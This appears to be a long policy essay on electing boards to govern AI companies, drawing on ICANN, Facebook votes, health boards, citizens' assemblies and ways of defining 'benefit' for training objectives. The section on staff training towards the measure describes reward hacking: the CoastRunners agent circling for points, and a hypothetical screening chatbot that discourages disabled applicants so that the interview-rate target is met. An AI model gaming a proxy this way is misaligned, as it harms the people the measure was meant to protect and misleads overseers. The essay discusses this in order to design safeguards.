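Campaign spending is hard to control in a worldwide election. The Scottish Government noted that Scotland's health board elections limited each candidate's spending to £250, but ICANN's planners accepted that they could not enforce any limit. In an AI company's election, many voters would also ask a chatbot about the candidates, and the company could adjust the answers. The rules should require the company's products to use the election authority's information about candidates, and let the authority test whether they do.

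### Counting the votes

| Region | Members | Votes | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach |
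| Total | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | |

One vote in Africa carried as much weight as 136 in Asia and the Pacific. ICANN's planners expected later worldwide elections for four more seats to correct some of this imbalance. ICANN's results count slightly more members than its September total.

Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had more than half of the first choices, the candidate with the fewest votes was eliminated, and each of those votes went to the voter's next choice. In four regions, a candidate won a majority in the first round. In North America, Auerbach started with 1,075 votes, 31 percent of the total, and won in the fifth round.

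When one ballot fills several seats, a version of this method, the single transferable vote, can protect minorities. Scotland's health boards used it. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, and votes above the quota pass to the voters' next choices. With $V$ votes and $S$ seats, the quota is

$$Q = \left\lfloor \frac{V}{S+1} \right\rfloor + 1$$

If all 101,500 people at the screening company voted for nine directors, the quota would be 10,151. The 10,000 disabled applicants would fall 151 votes short of a guaranteed seat, and parents who had taken time off for their children could easily make up the difference. Nobody would have to tell the authority about a disability. This is a strong argument for using this method instead of a reserved seat, at least where the minority is large enough to come close to a quota.

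ICANN never held a second election of this kind. The Carter Center had suggested improvements, including a bigger server, more languages and an outside contractor to manage the voter roll. But in early 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that self-selected voters whom nobody could verify were a poor basis for choosing directors. Later that year ICANN replaced the elected seats with ones filled by a nominating committee.

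### Facebook's votes on its rules

Facebook already had a voter roll, because every active user had an account. In 2009, after protests over who controlled users' information, it promised users a say in changes to its site rules. According to the privacy group EPIC, 7,000 comments on a proposed change would trigger a vote, and the result would bind Facebook only if 30 percent of active users took part. Users could vote on rule changes but not on who ran the company.

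In April 2009, more than 600,000 of Facebook's about 200 million users voted in its first user vote (Ortutay 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). For the result to be binding, 60 million users, or 30 percent, had to vote. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, Facebook adopted the new rules anyway because 74.4 percent of voters had supported them, and said it would consider lowering the threshold. Three years later the threshold was still 30 percent.

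In June 2012, 297,883 of 342,632 voters (87 percent) voted to keep Facebook's existing rules, according to Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook, which had more than 900 million users, treated the result as advice and adopted its proposed changes.

In November the company proposed to end the votes, and it put this and other changes to a vote. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications, announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that 589,141 of 668,872 voters (88 percent) had chosen the old rules. He said that the company had publicised the vote by email and in users' news feeds. For the result to be binding, about 450 times as many people would have had to vote. Facebook adopted the changes that day.

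Facebook gave two main reasons for ending the votes. The first was that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality (Schrage, 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). Consumer Watchdog reported that privacy activists had been copying and pasting comments to force votes. Facebook could have raised the trigger to deal with this, since 7,000 people were a far smaller share of its users in 2012 than in 2009. The second reason was that the company had grown, had listed its shares, and now answered to regulators. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) listed American and Irish regulators that audited its privacy practices or oversaw it as a public company. But regulators enforce the law, and users might reasonably object to a legal change.

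The 30 percent turnout threshold caused most of the problem. People who ignored the vote had the same effect as supporters of the company's proposal, and real supporters had a reason to stay away, because their votes could help opponents reach the threshold. In a board election, a similar threshold would keep the sitting directors in office whenever turnout was low, so a company that sent out the voting notices could benefit from sending them badly. An elected AI board should therefore take office regardless of turnout.

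### Whether low turnout is peculiar to online votes

| Vote | People on the roll | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, April 2009 | About 200 million users | 0.3% |
| Facebook, June 2012 | Over 900 million users | 0.04% |
| Facebook, December 2012 | Over 1 billion users | 0.07% |
| Fife health board, 2010 | Registered electors | 13.9% |
| Dumfries and Galloway health board, 2010 | Registered electors | 22.6% |
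| New Zealand health boards, 2016 | Eligible voters | 41% |
| ICANN, 2000 | 76,502 people who had joined | 44.5% |

ICANN's turnout is highest mainly because people with no interest never joined. The Carter Center estimated that hundreds of millions of people could have joined. As a share of even 200 million people, turnout was under 0.02 percent, lower than in any of Facebook's votes.

The Scottish figures come from postal elections for bodies that ran local hospitals, so the internet alone cannot explain low turnout. The Scottish Government's *Evaluation of the Health Board Elections and Alternative Pilots* found that many electors knew little about the boards or did not know they existed. People aged 60 to 80 were more than twice as likely to vote as people aged 18 to 40. The pilots also allowed 16- and 17-year-olds to vote, and their turnout was 12.9 percent in Dumfries and Galloway and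 7 percent in Fife.

New Zealand did better largely because it held health board elections together with council elections. Health board turnout fell from 50 percent in 2001 to 43 percent in 2007, when district council turnout was 49 percent, according to the Otago Daily Times' *District health board elections questioned*. It rose to almost half in 2010 and then fell to 41 percent in 2016, according to RNZ's *DHB model under scrutiny ahead of body elections* (2019). Council turnout also rose in 2010, which the Department of Internal Affairs' *Local Authority Election Statistics 2019* attributes partly to the first election for Auckland's merged council and to an earthquake near Christchurch. Neither had much to do with who sat on health boards. AI companies could likewise share an electoral roll and a polling day, so that people who came to vote in one company's election would see the others.

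Turnout in Scotland was low, but 130 people stood for 22 seats, some of them to stop a hospital closing. Most candidates were white, male and middle-aged or older, much like the directors ministers used to appoint, though roughly equal numbers of men and women won. On one board, directors began to vote more often and to ask for their dissent to be recorded in the minutes. The evaluators saw no sign that parties or local campaigns had taken over. New Zealand, where elections did not reliably produce Māori members, continued to appoint some directors.

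The elected members may have had too little to decide. According to a British Medical Association official quoted in Herald Scotland, the members felt their role was to "rubber stamp" the executives' decisions. Robin Gauld of the University of Otago told RNZ that New Zealanders did not see elected members making any difference to their access to care. In both countries the government set the boards' budgets and priorities. An AI board with power over training might attract more voters because it would have more to decide, but people would also have more reason to try to capture it.

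Scotland never extended the elections to its other boards, which would have cost at least £11 million each time. Saskatchewan in Canada had already given up its elected health boards in 2001. Its government blamed the cost, the lack of candidates and the poor turnout, in a passage that the Scottish Government reproduced. New Zealand abolished its boards in 2022, in a wider reorganisation of its health service.

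### Disputes and recall

ICANN had no independent body to hear election disputes. The monitoring committee it planned never started work. When activists asked for more time to register, the managers refused. When a fault blocked voting in the last hour, ICANN and election.com immediately agreed to keep the polls open for another 30 minutes. The extension was sensible, and the candidates accepted the results, but a losing candidate who objected could have appealed only to the people who had made the decision.

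An AI company's election needs a tribunal that neither the managers nor the sitting directors appoint. It should be able to correct the voter roll before voting starts, and to order a recount or a new election within a fixed time afterwards. Otherwise a company could dispute the result until the directors' term was nearly over.

Recall, a vote to remove a director before her term ends, is harder to design for a worldwide electorate. In Britain, if an MP receives a prison sentence or a long suspension, 10 percent of the registered voters in the constituency can force a by-election by signing a petition. With a billion registered voters, 10 percent would be 100 million people, about 150 times as many as took part in Facebook's last vote. California instead requires signatures equal to 12 percent of the votes in the last election for governor. In ICANN's African region, that rule would have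 required 16 signatures.

A better rule for recalling directors might require signatures equal to a share of the votes cast, with a fixed minimum, and from several countries. The company should have no part in the petition, since it could otherwise pay for a campaign against any director who delayed a profitable model. Two-year terms would make recall less necessary.

Voters also need protection against a higher authority removing the board members they elected. New Zealand's parliament cancelled one district health board's election through the *New Zealand Public Health and Disability (Waikato DHB) Elections Act 2019*, while a commissioner was running the board in place of its members.

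### Election or selection by lot

Selection by lot would eliminate campaigns and low turnout. Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed it for governing AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was then a researcher at the philanthropy Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. They argue that a random group brings in experiences that other bodies miss, so its recommendations match the public's preferences better and people accept them more readily. The OECD had counted nearly 600 uses of the method by governments over 20 years, and Meta had gathered 6,000 randomly selected users to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

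In one imagined design, a global assembly would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, and local assemblies would write detailed policies. The United Nations would commission the global assembly, and people who had already served on such assemblies would help to run it.

The best-known success of assemblies chosen by lottery is in Ireland, where citizens' assemblies discussed same-sex marriage and abortion. But a lottery doesn't give everyone a say, and Ireland changed its constitution only after all its voters could vote on the changes in referendums.

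Landemore and Tang returned to the idea in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) compares the race between companies and between countries to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for days. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will settle for a hare if he doubts the others will stay. Similarly, a company or government might prefer a shared slowdown but still race because it expects its rivals to.

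On this view the competitors need assurance more than they need a world authority to coerce them. They need a way to verify that others are keeping the agreed pace, and a witness whom all of them believe. Evaluators whom the companies engage, working to the companies' own risk thresholds, would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang's answer is a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both the companies and national governments. (One Project's Global AI Assembly has a wider task, since it would also set goals for AI.)

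A board elected for one company would be a poor witness of this kind because competitors would see it as part of that company. It is less certain whether they would believe an assembly. A government that distrusts foreign evaluators may also distrust foreign citizens, and it could pressure members who live under its rule.

For governing a single company, the clearest advantages of a lottery are privacy and lower cost. The authority would have to verify only the people it drew and their replacements, so a patient usually wouldn't have to disclose their medical history. But the authority would still need a list to draw from, and many people invited to an assembly decline, which brings back some of the self-selection the lottery was supposed to remove.

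A small board is also a poor sample. Disabled applicants make up about 9.9 percent of the screening company's electorate. The chance that nine random draws include none of them is

$$(1 - 0.099)^{9} \approx 0.39$$

With 100 draws the chance is about 3 in 100,000. A nine-member board would therefore need quotas, and the authority would have to ask the people it drew about their disabilities.

Elections let affected people help authorise the directors who will decide on their behalf, whereas a member chosen by lot has authority only from whoever set up the draw. This form of consent is weak when 86 percent of electors don't vote, as in Fife, but they all had the chance to. Voters also know whom they are choosing and what those candidates have promised, while members chosen by lot have made no promises. Scots who wanted to keep a hospital open could find candidates who had promised to fight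 for it, and could complain to them afterwards.

Elected directors also know that voters can replace them. A director chosen by lot leaves at the end of her term however well she did the job, and has less reason to stand up to managers who will remain after she leaves. But voters can punish a director only if there is another election. ICANN's five elected directors never faced their voters again, and Facebook ended its votes against the wishes of nearly nine in ten of those who voted. Voters would therefore need a veto over changes to the founding documents.

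Election is better than a lottery for choosing a permanent board that can give orders to engineers and dismiss them, but a lottery is useful earlier in the process. For each election, the authority could draw a new group of a few hundred affected people by lot to interview possible candidates and choose most of the names on the ballot. ICANN gave this job to a committee that its own board chose.

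## Defining benefit

People can elect directors without agreeing on what the company's AI is supposed to achieve. A board with the power to define benefit would also have to decide how much harm to some people is acceptable in return for good to others. Existing company purposes, such as OpenAI's, don't help it much.

### What OpenAI's purpose leaves open

OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general, pointed out that building AGI is not itself the purpose. OpenAI's Charter counts the purpose as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others to build AGI that benefits everyone. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI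 first, and to start helping it. In principle, OpenAI could therefore serve its purpose by not training a model.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings. The filing for 2022 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The one submitted in late 2025 left out "safely" and the clause about money, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The legally binding purpose is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so these changes matter less than they seem to. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI preserved the certificate's wording and required the company to adopt the same mission.

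Directors must decide safety and security questions based on the mission alone, but the memorandum does not define "benefit". Suppose a new model gives doctors better answers in most cases but misses a few dangerous drug interactions that the old model caught. A director could cite the mission to support either releasing it or waiting.

Whether the new model is a benefit depends partly on what the director compares it with. It may help nearly every patient compared with having no chatbot, yet harm a few compared with the old model. The director would also need to know whether "all of humanity" means each person or humanity in total. In an early filing, OpenAI (2017) wrote of benefiting "humanity as a whole", which is compatible with losses for some people, but also of spreading the benefits widely and evenly. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, in *The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission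 Report* (2025), took the strict reading: "All means all - no exceptions, no exclusions, no one left out." Taken literally, this standard would rule out almost any important technology, since somebody usually loses a job or a business to it.

The purpose doesn't specify a time period either. A chatbot might improve a junior doctor's diagnoses this year but leave her less able to make them alone in ten years. The purpose also doesn't specify which losses are acceptable, such as whether a thousand quicker recoveries would justify one avoidable death. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office describes as "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. She would have to answer the same questions to judge whether OpenAI had served them.

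Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to explain in its charter what benefiting all of humanity means. The memorandum requires public reports on progress toward the mission at least once a year, and without such an explanation it is hard to see how anyone could check them. Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first report, including how the safety committee has used its powers and how directors on both boards handle conflicts. All eight concern oversight and control, so readers would learn a good deal about who was checking the company but not whether people were better off.

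### Rival definitions

Preferences, welfare and capabilities are three accounts of what is good for one person. Rights and fairness matter when a choice helps some people and harms others. A board will probably need to draw on both sets of ideas.

On the preference account, an outcome benefits a person if it gives her more of what she prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the dominant approach among researchers who try to make AI systems follow human values. The account is attractive because nobody has to tell people what is good for them. But people adapt their preferences to what they think they can get, as the economist Amartya Sen argued. For example, after fifty rejections, a disabled accountant may apply only for work far below her training. Software that finds her such work would satisfy her preferences but leave her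 badly off.

Defenders can reply that what counts is what she would prefer if she were rational and well informed. This helps if she has underestimated her chances, but not if the rejections have changed what she wants, because then she isn't missing any facts. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others.

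Welfare means how well a person's life goes for her, whether or not she would choose the things that make it go well. Gabriel's list of these things includes health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Defining benefit as welfare risks paternalism, because directors who think they know what is good for the accountant could overrule her. Gabriel replies that people disagree fairly little about the core elements of a good life. Autonomy is one of them, so overruling her also counts as a loss, though someone still has to decide how large it is.

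Capabilities are what a person is actually able to do and be. On this account, which Sen developed with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the accountant benefits from a real chance of an accounting job even if she turns it down. This avoids the problem of adapted preferences and some of the paternalism. However, someone has to list and rank the capabilities, and a company would be tempted to list the ones its products improve. Gabriel notes that there is some agreement across cultures on capability measures, and an elected board would let affected people amend the list. They might still disagree about how to weigh a better chance of work against keeping an illness private.

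A right is a claim that others may not override just because doing so would produce a larger total benefit. Punishing an innocent person would be wrong, for example, even if it prevented a riot. Rights alone give an incomplete definition of benefit, because most decisions violate nobody's rights, and rights can also conflict. A strict right to medical privacy could stop the board from checking whether the software treats disabled applicants fairly. The usual answer is to reserve rights for serious wrongs and use another definition to choose among the remaining options. Even then, Gabriel warns, it may be difficult to guarantee that a system trained to maximise a score will respect rights.

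Fair treatment of competing claims means that the board can justify its choice to each person affected, given the strength of her claim. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the choice must follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this test to a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy such a model, so adding up their preferences would favour it, but the copyright holders could reasonably reject it and might deserve a veto. In other versions, the board gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, or tries to narrow the gap between groups.

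The main objection to fairness is that it can reduce the total benefit too much. If the worst-off person always came first, a tiny gain for her would outweigh large gains for millions. A board can avoid this by giving worse-off people extra, but limited, weight.

### Two objectives for the screening company

Suppose the job-screening company can choose between two training objectives. Objective A rewards the model for predicting who will stay in a job longest. Objective B rewards it for predicting how well people will do the work, and ignores breaks in their work history. Both match applicants to jobs better than the present software, so either can increase the total benefit.

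Objective A gives each of the 90,000 applicants without a disability 10 points and costs each of the 10,000 disabled applicants 20, because it penalises their breaks for medical treatment more heavily. Objective B gives the first group 6 points each and the second group 2. The points are invented. They measure the change from the present software on whichever account of a person's good the board has adopted, and they leave out employers and data labellers. The totals are

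$$A:\; 90{,}000 \times 10 - 10{,}000 \times 20 = 700{,}000$$

$$B:\; 90{,}000 \times 6 + 10{,}000 \times 2 = 560{,}000$$

| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 700,000 against 560,000 | A |
| Majority vote, everyone self-interested | 90,000 against 10,000 | A |
| Votes weighted by stakes | 360,000 against 220,000 | A |
| No group worse off than now | A costs disabled applicants 20 points each | B |
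| Best result for the group that does worst | −20 against +2 | B |
| A disabled applicant's points count double | 500,000 against 580,000 | B |

Weighting votes by stakes doesn't protect the disabled applicants here. Each has 22 points at stake and each other applicant only 4, but there are nine times as many other applicants, so their combined vote is larger. Cohen and Suzor (2024) make a similar point in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* about quadratic voting, which lets people put more votes behind what they care about most. It takes the strength of people's preferences into account but doesn't restrain a majority strongly opposed to equality.

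There is a serious mathematical argument for choosing by the total. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, and that each person's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. Suppose an AI system's preferences obey them too, and that the system prefers any option that everyone prefers. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

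$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't require equal weights, so a board could accept it and still choose B, which has the higher weighted sum whenever a disabled applicant's weight is more than about 1.64 times anyone else's. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights, in which someone chooses without knowing which person she will turn out to be. She would expect 7 points from A and 5.6 from B, and would prefer A if she didn't mind risk. A more cautious person might well prefer B, because A carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points.

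Supporters of A could also propose compensation. If points were money, taking about 2.4 from each of the other applicants would provide 22 for each disabled applicant. The disabled applicants would then be as well off as under B, and everyone else would be better off. This is a good argument for A if the company actually pays the compensation, but if it doesn't, the disabled applicants are worse off than under B.

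The rule against making any group worse off gives the more attractive answer here, but it is seriously flawed because it protects unfair advantages as firmly as fair ones. It would stop the board from dropping the existing penalty for gaps in a work history, because applicants without gaps would lose slightly. A better rule is that no group already doing worse than the others may lose further. This rule excludes A but lets the board drop the penalty.

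On the board with seats divided five, three and one, the other applicants' five directors could vote together for their own group's advantage, defining benefit as the largest total and then choosing A. The founding documents should therefore contain the limit on harm, or at least require six votes to change it.

### From a definition to a mandate

Engineers cannot do much with an instruction to improve applicants' welfare fairly. They need a mandate specific enough to show whether they have failed. For the screening company, it might consist of these rules:

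- The board compares each new version with the software in use when its term began, and once a term with screening by people.
- An independent auditor reports interviews, job offers and complaints every three months, separately for disabled applicants and other applicants, and for smaller groups where the numbers allow.
- The company withdraws a version if any group that already does worse than the others loses more than one percentage point in its chance of an interview.
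- The training objective lapses after 12 months unless the board renews it and publishes its reasons.
- Any organisation with at least 200 applicants as members can challenge the objective or the measures before an independent panel, which must answer within 60 days.

The one-point margin allows for chance variation between quarters. Like the other numbers, it is only an example, but each rule closes a loophole. For instance, if disabled applicants were 5 points better off when people read the applications, Objective B would improve on the present software but still leave them 3 points below that level. A company that could choose the baseline after seeing the results would naturally choose the present software. If each version were compared only with the previous one, a series of tolerable small losses could also add up to a large one.

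Reporting by group matters because an overall average can conceal losses. Objective A raises the average applicant's score by 7 points and B by only 5.6, so A would look better if a company published only averages. A group's average can conceal losses too. The 2-point average gain for disabled applicants could mean that 5,000 people gained 10 points each and 5,000 lost 6, perhaps because the software handles deafness much better than long illness.

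Raters can also distort a measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. If 95 of 100 raters see nothing wrong with a rejection letter that disabled people find insulting, the letter scores 95 percent. The company could instead give more weight to raters whom the harm would directly affect, but it would need to know who they are.

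A review date is useful because nobody can foresee every effect of a new model. An early review date suits a rule about rejection letters. To measure effects that take years to appear, such as people no longer applying, the auditor would have to follow the same applicants for longer than one board term.

Not all of this belongs in a company's charter, despite Tech Policy Press's advice to OpenAI. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's company cannot change its stated mission without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before giving it. This procedure suits a limit on harm, which should be hard to remove, but it would be clumsy for measures that the board may need to replace every year.

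### When staff train towards the measure

Researchers trained an AI agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for its score. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel uses the case to show the danger of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Even a proxy that is almost right can lead to disastrous results when a system pursues it as far as it can.

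The screening company's measures are proxies too. Suppose the board wants to raise disabled applicants' chance of an interview from 10 to 20 percent. The company also runs a chatbot that helps people apply, and staff reward it whenever the interview rate for disabled applicants rises. The chatbot learns to suggest to people with poor prospects that they look elsewhere. Of the 10,000 disabled people who would have applied, 5,000 give up, all of whom the software would have rejected. The other 5,000 still get 1,000 interviews, so the rate doubles to 20 percent and the company meets its target without interviewing any more disabled people.

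The chatbot could have learned to discourage people from applying without anyone at the company cheating. The engineers trained it on the board's own measure, and discouraging people was easier than finding them interviews. If the board counted everyone who opens the application form, the chatbot might learn to discourage people before they open it.

A milder version of the problem appears even when nobody trains on the measure and staff only use it to choose between finished models. Suppose each model's measured benefit $M$ is its true benefit $T$ plus an unrelated error $e$. Count all three from their averages, and assume that $T$ and $e$ follow normal distributions. The true benefit to expect from a model that scores $m$ is then

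$$E[T \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the true benefit and the error. If the two are equal, a model that scores 8 points above average is really only about 4 points better, because part of its high score is luck. Training on the measure is usually worse than this, since the model can then learn to produce the error.

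The board can best protect itself by withholding some measures from the engineers. The election authority could telephone a random sample of disabled jobseekers each year, including people who never applied, and ask whether they had found work. If the interview rate doubled but the survey showed no change, the board would have good reason to doubt the rate. The authority should change some of the questions at each review, because staff will eventually guess what it asks. The board should also ask for totals as well as rates. In the example, it would have seen the problem at once, because the number of interviews was still 1,000.

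None of this is a reason to do without measures. A board that can't tell whether its mandate is working has to take the engineers' word for it. (How an objective becomes part of training is a separate problem.)

### Letting people contest the definition

Cohen and Suzor, two Australian legal scholars, argue that there can be no final definition of the public interest. Nearly everyone supports it, partly because people can read their own values into it. A popular vote doesn't settle what it means. Everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, for instance, but a majority may not recognise a threat to it that only a small group experiences. Public meetings can have a similar weakness if the organiser decides who attends and what they may discuss. Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that companies mostly consult the public on narrow questions and late in the process.

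They therefore want people outside a company to be able to challenge its decisions after it has made them. Challengers need to be able to organise, because a single rejected applicant has neither the time nor the evidence to show a pattern. Most existing appeal systems handle individual complaints. A disability organisation that could bring one challenge for thousands of applicants would do much better than an applicant acting alone, and it should qualify by meeting published criteria, not by invitation from the company.

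Challengers also need more than one powerful body to appeal to. If the directors who adopted objective A also judged complaints about it, they would have a reason to reject those complaints. Cohen and Suzor prefer several partly independent bodies that check one another and have to explain their decisions. They cite OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 without giving staff and investors clear and persuasive reasons, then gave way under pressure from employees and Microsoft. An elected board that didn't publish its reasons could likewise be forced to give up its definition of benefit.

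Finally, challengers need information that the company doesn't control. Cohen and Suzor suggest independent auditors whom companies replace periodically, public databases where people can report harm, and rights to request documents. They point to Australia's robodebt scheme, in which the government unlawfully used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients. Exposing the scheme's errors took direct complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman and several parliamentary inquiries, and a royal commission followed. The case supports having several routes of challenge, but it also shows that people may wait a long time when none of them can stop a decision quickly. Cohen and Suzor present their designs as tentative, and there is little evidence that such designs would work inside an AI company.

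The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, which OpenAI set up in April 2025 to advise on the nonprofit's philanthropy, heard similar complaints. Over three months, its five members consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations. Organisers, parents, researchers and young people told them that consultation too often comes after decisions have been made. The commission recommended that the nonprofit show communities how their input had changed its actions, or explain why it had not. It also asked for ways to register dissent and obtain redress, and for an independent public report card on OpenAI and its competitors.

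The commission's own idea of benefit is closest to capabilities. It would judge the nonprofit by whether it builds people's capacities, strengthens their sense of belonging and gives them a share in shaping the future. Those are reasonable aims for grants, but a board couldn't use them to choose between objectives A and B without measures and a rule for losses. By the commission's own count, the organisations it heard from represented some 7 million Americans, so the patient in Kenya had no part in discussing what benefits all of humanity. The commission admitted that its scope was limited and that some communities were sceptical of the process because earlier researchers had taken their knowledge and given little back.

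Newsday reported that the recommendations did not bind OpenAI. In a statement published by OpenAI, its directors thanked the commission, called the contributions of the community leaders and practitioners who had spoken to it "valuable input", and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any particular recommendation. The people the commission consulted could not vote on the directors. If affected people elected the board, they could vote out directors who ignored them, but a minority such as the disabled applicants would still need the independent panel, because the majority might be happy with objective A.

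## Turning board decisions into training objectives

A board can clearly define benefit and still leave most of a model's behaviour to the engineers. Suppose the directors of the job-screening company decide that gaps in work history should no longer count against applicants. Staff still have to choose which applications to train the model on, which answers to reward and which tests the model must pass. Any of these choices could weaken the board's decision, even if everyone involved intends to carry it out.

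### Where a board could act

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in a model's development at which affected people could take part, from authorising its use to adjusting its answers after release. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not design or test an institution. Six of these points matter most for an elected board.

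| Point | What the board decides | What staff must translate | How the board can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which kinds of records the model learns from, and in what shares | Sources, filters and sampling | An auditor examines a random sample of the records |
| Objective | How much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups | The reward formula and its weights | Staff report results for several settings |
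| Human judgements | Who rates the answers, and what to do when raters disagree | Questions and guidelines for raters | A second panel rates a sample again |
| Model constitution | The principles, and which comes first in a conflict | Wording and training questions | Outside evaluators test each principle |
| Tests | Which harms to look for, and the limits | Test questions and scoring | Evaluators add questions that staff have not seen |
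| Release | Whether the model met the limits | A report of the results | An auditor compares the tests with results in use |

People seldom have views about individual training records, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest asking them about types of data and turning their answers into shares of the training data. The screening company's board might decide that half the records should be samples of applicants' work and half employers' past decisions, which reflect the employers' old habits. An auditor could estimate the real shares to within about five percentage points from 400 records drawn at random. She should also read some of the records, because staff decide what counts as a work sample.

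Directors would find the objective harder to judge. Suppose staff reward the model according to

$$R = A - \lambda G$$

where $A$ is the percentage of people hired on its recommendation who are still in the job a year later, $G$ is the gap between the two groups' interview rates in percentage points, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the gap counts. Few directors could say whether $\lambda$ should be 0.1 or 0.5. They could choose much more easily between three trial versions (the figures are invented):

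| Version | Still in the job after a year | Gap in interview rates | Values of $\lambda$ that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11 points | Below 0.17 |
| 2 | 79% | 5 points | 0.17 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 76% | 0 points | Above 0.6 |

Directors who pick version 2 are telling staff to set $\lambda$ between 0.17 and 0.6, and they don't need to know what $\lambda$ is to do so. Trial versions take computing time, and staff choose which ones to build, so the board should be able to ask for others.

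Staff who train a model on human judgements have to decide how to record disagreement. If 70 of 100 labellers would interview an applicant who took two years off work, staff can record either "interview" or 70 percent. Bachmann and colleagues note that recording the percentage preserves legitimate disagreement and has sometimes made models more accurate. It makes less sense if the 30 dissenters were careless. A second panel that includes people with breaks in their own work histories could help the board judge whether the disagreement was careless or legitimate.

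Bachmann and colleagues want people to agree on a test's limits before development starts. They suggest taking the median when people disagree about a number, since one person can't move it much by naming an extreme figure. Suppose the screening company's nine directors vote on the largest acceptable gap in interview rates. The five whom other applicants elected say 6 points, the employers' director says 4, and the three whom disabled applicants elected say 1. The average is about 4.1, but the five could raise it to 6 by each asking for 9.4. The median is already 6. Using the median removes the reward for exaggerating, but any five directors who agree on a number will set the result, however the other four vote.

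Affected people can probably help more with choosing which harms to test for than with designing the tests. In June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which risks from AI worried them most, so that the answers could inform tests and release criteria. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that the organisers saw no use in asking the public what evaluations to design, because people could name their worries but experts knew what was feasible to test.

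A limit also doesn't settle every release decision. Suppose the board allows a medical chatbot to sound wrongly certain in 2 percent of answers about drug interactions, and the model does so on 25 of 1,000 test questions. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.7 percent, so managers will argue, correctly, that the model may have met the limit. The board should decide in advance whether a model can be released when the result is this uncertain, or order a larger test.

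The company can change the model's behaviour after release without training, for example by giving it new standing instructions or different sources to search. If a board controls only training, staff could undo its decision in an afternoon, so the board's rules should cover these changes too.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing whether public input improved a system by comparing its answers with those it gives without using that input. If people prefer the answers given without it, something has gone wrong. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project made a similar comparison in 2023, when they trained one model on a constitution written by the public and another on Anthropic's own.

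### A constitution written by the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because pilot participants without that background had submitted off-topic statements. The screening could easily have excluded people who are affected by AI without knowing it, such as a patient whose doctor uses a chatbot.

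The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. Some removals were judgement calls. For example, the moderators cut a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. That reason would be weaker today because many models can now send messages.

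An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

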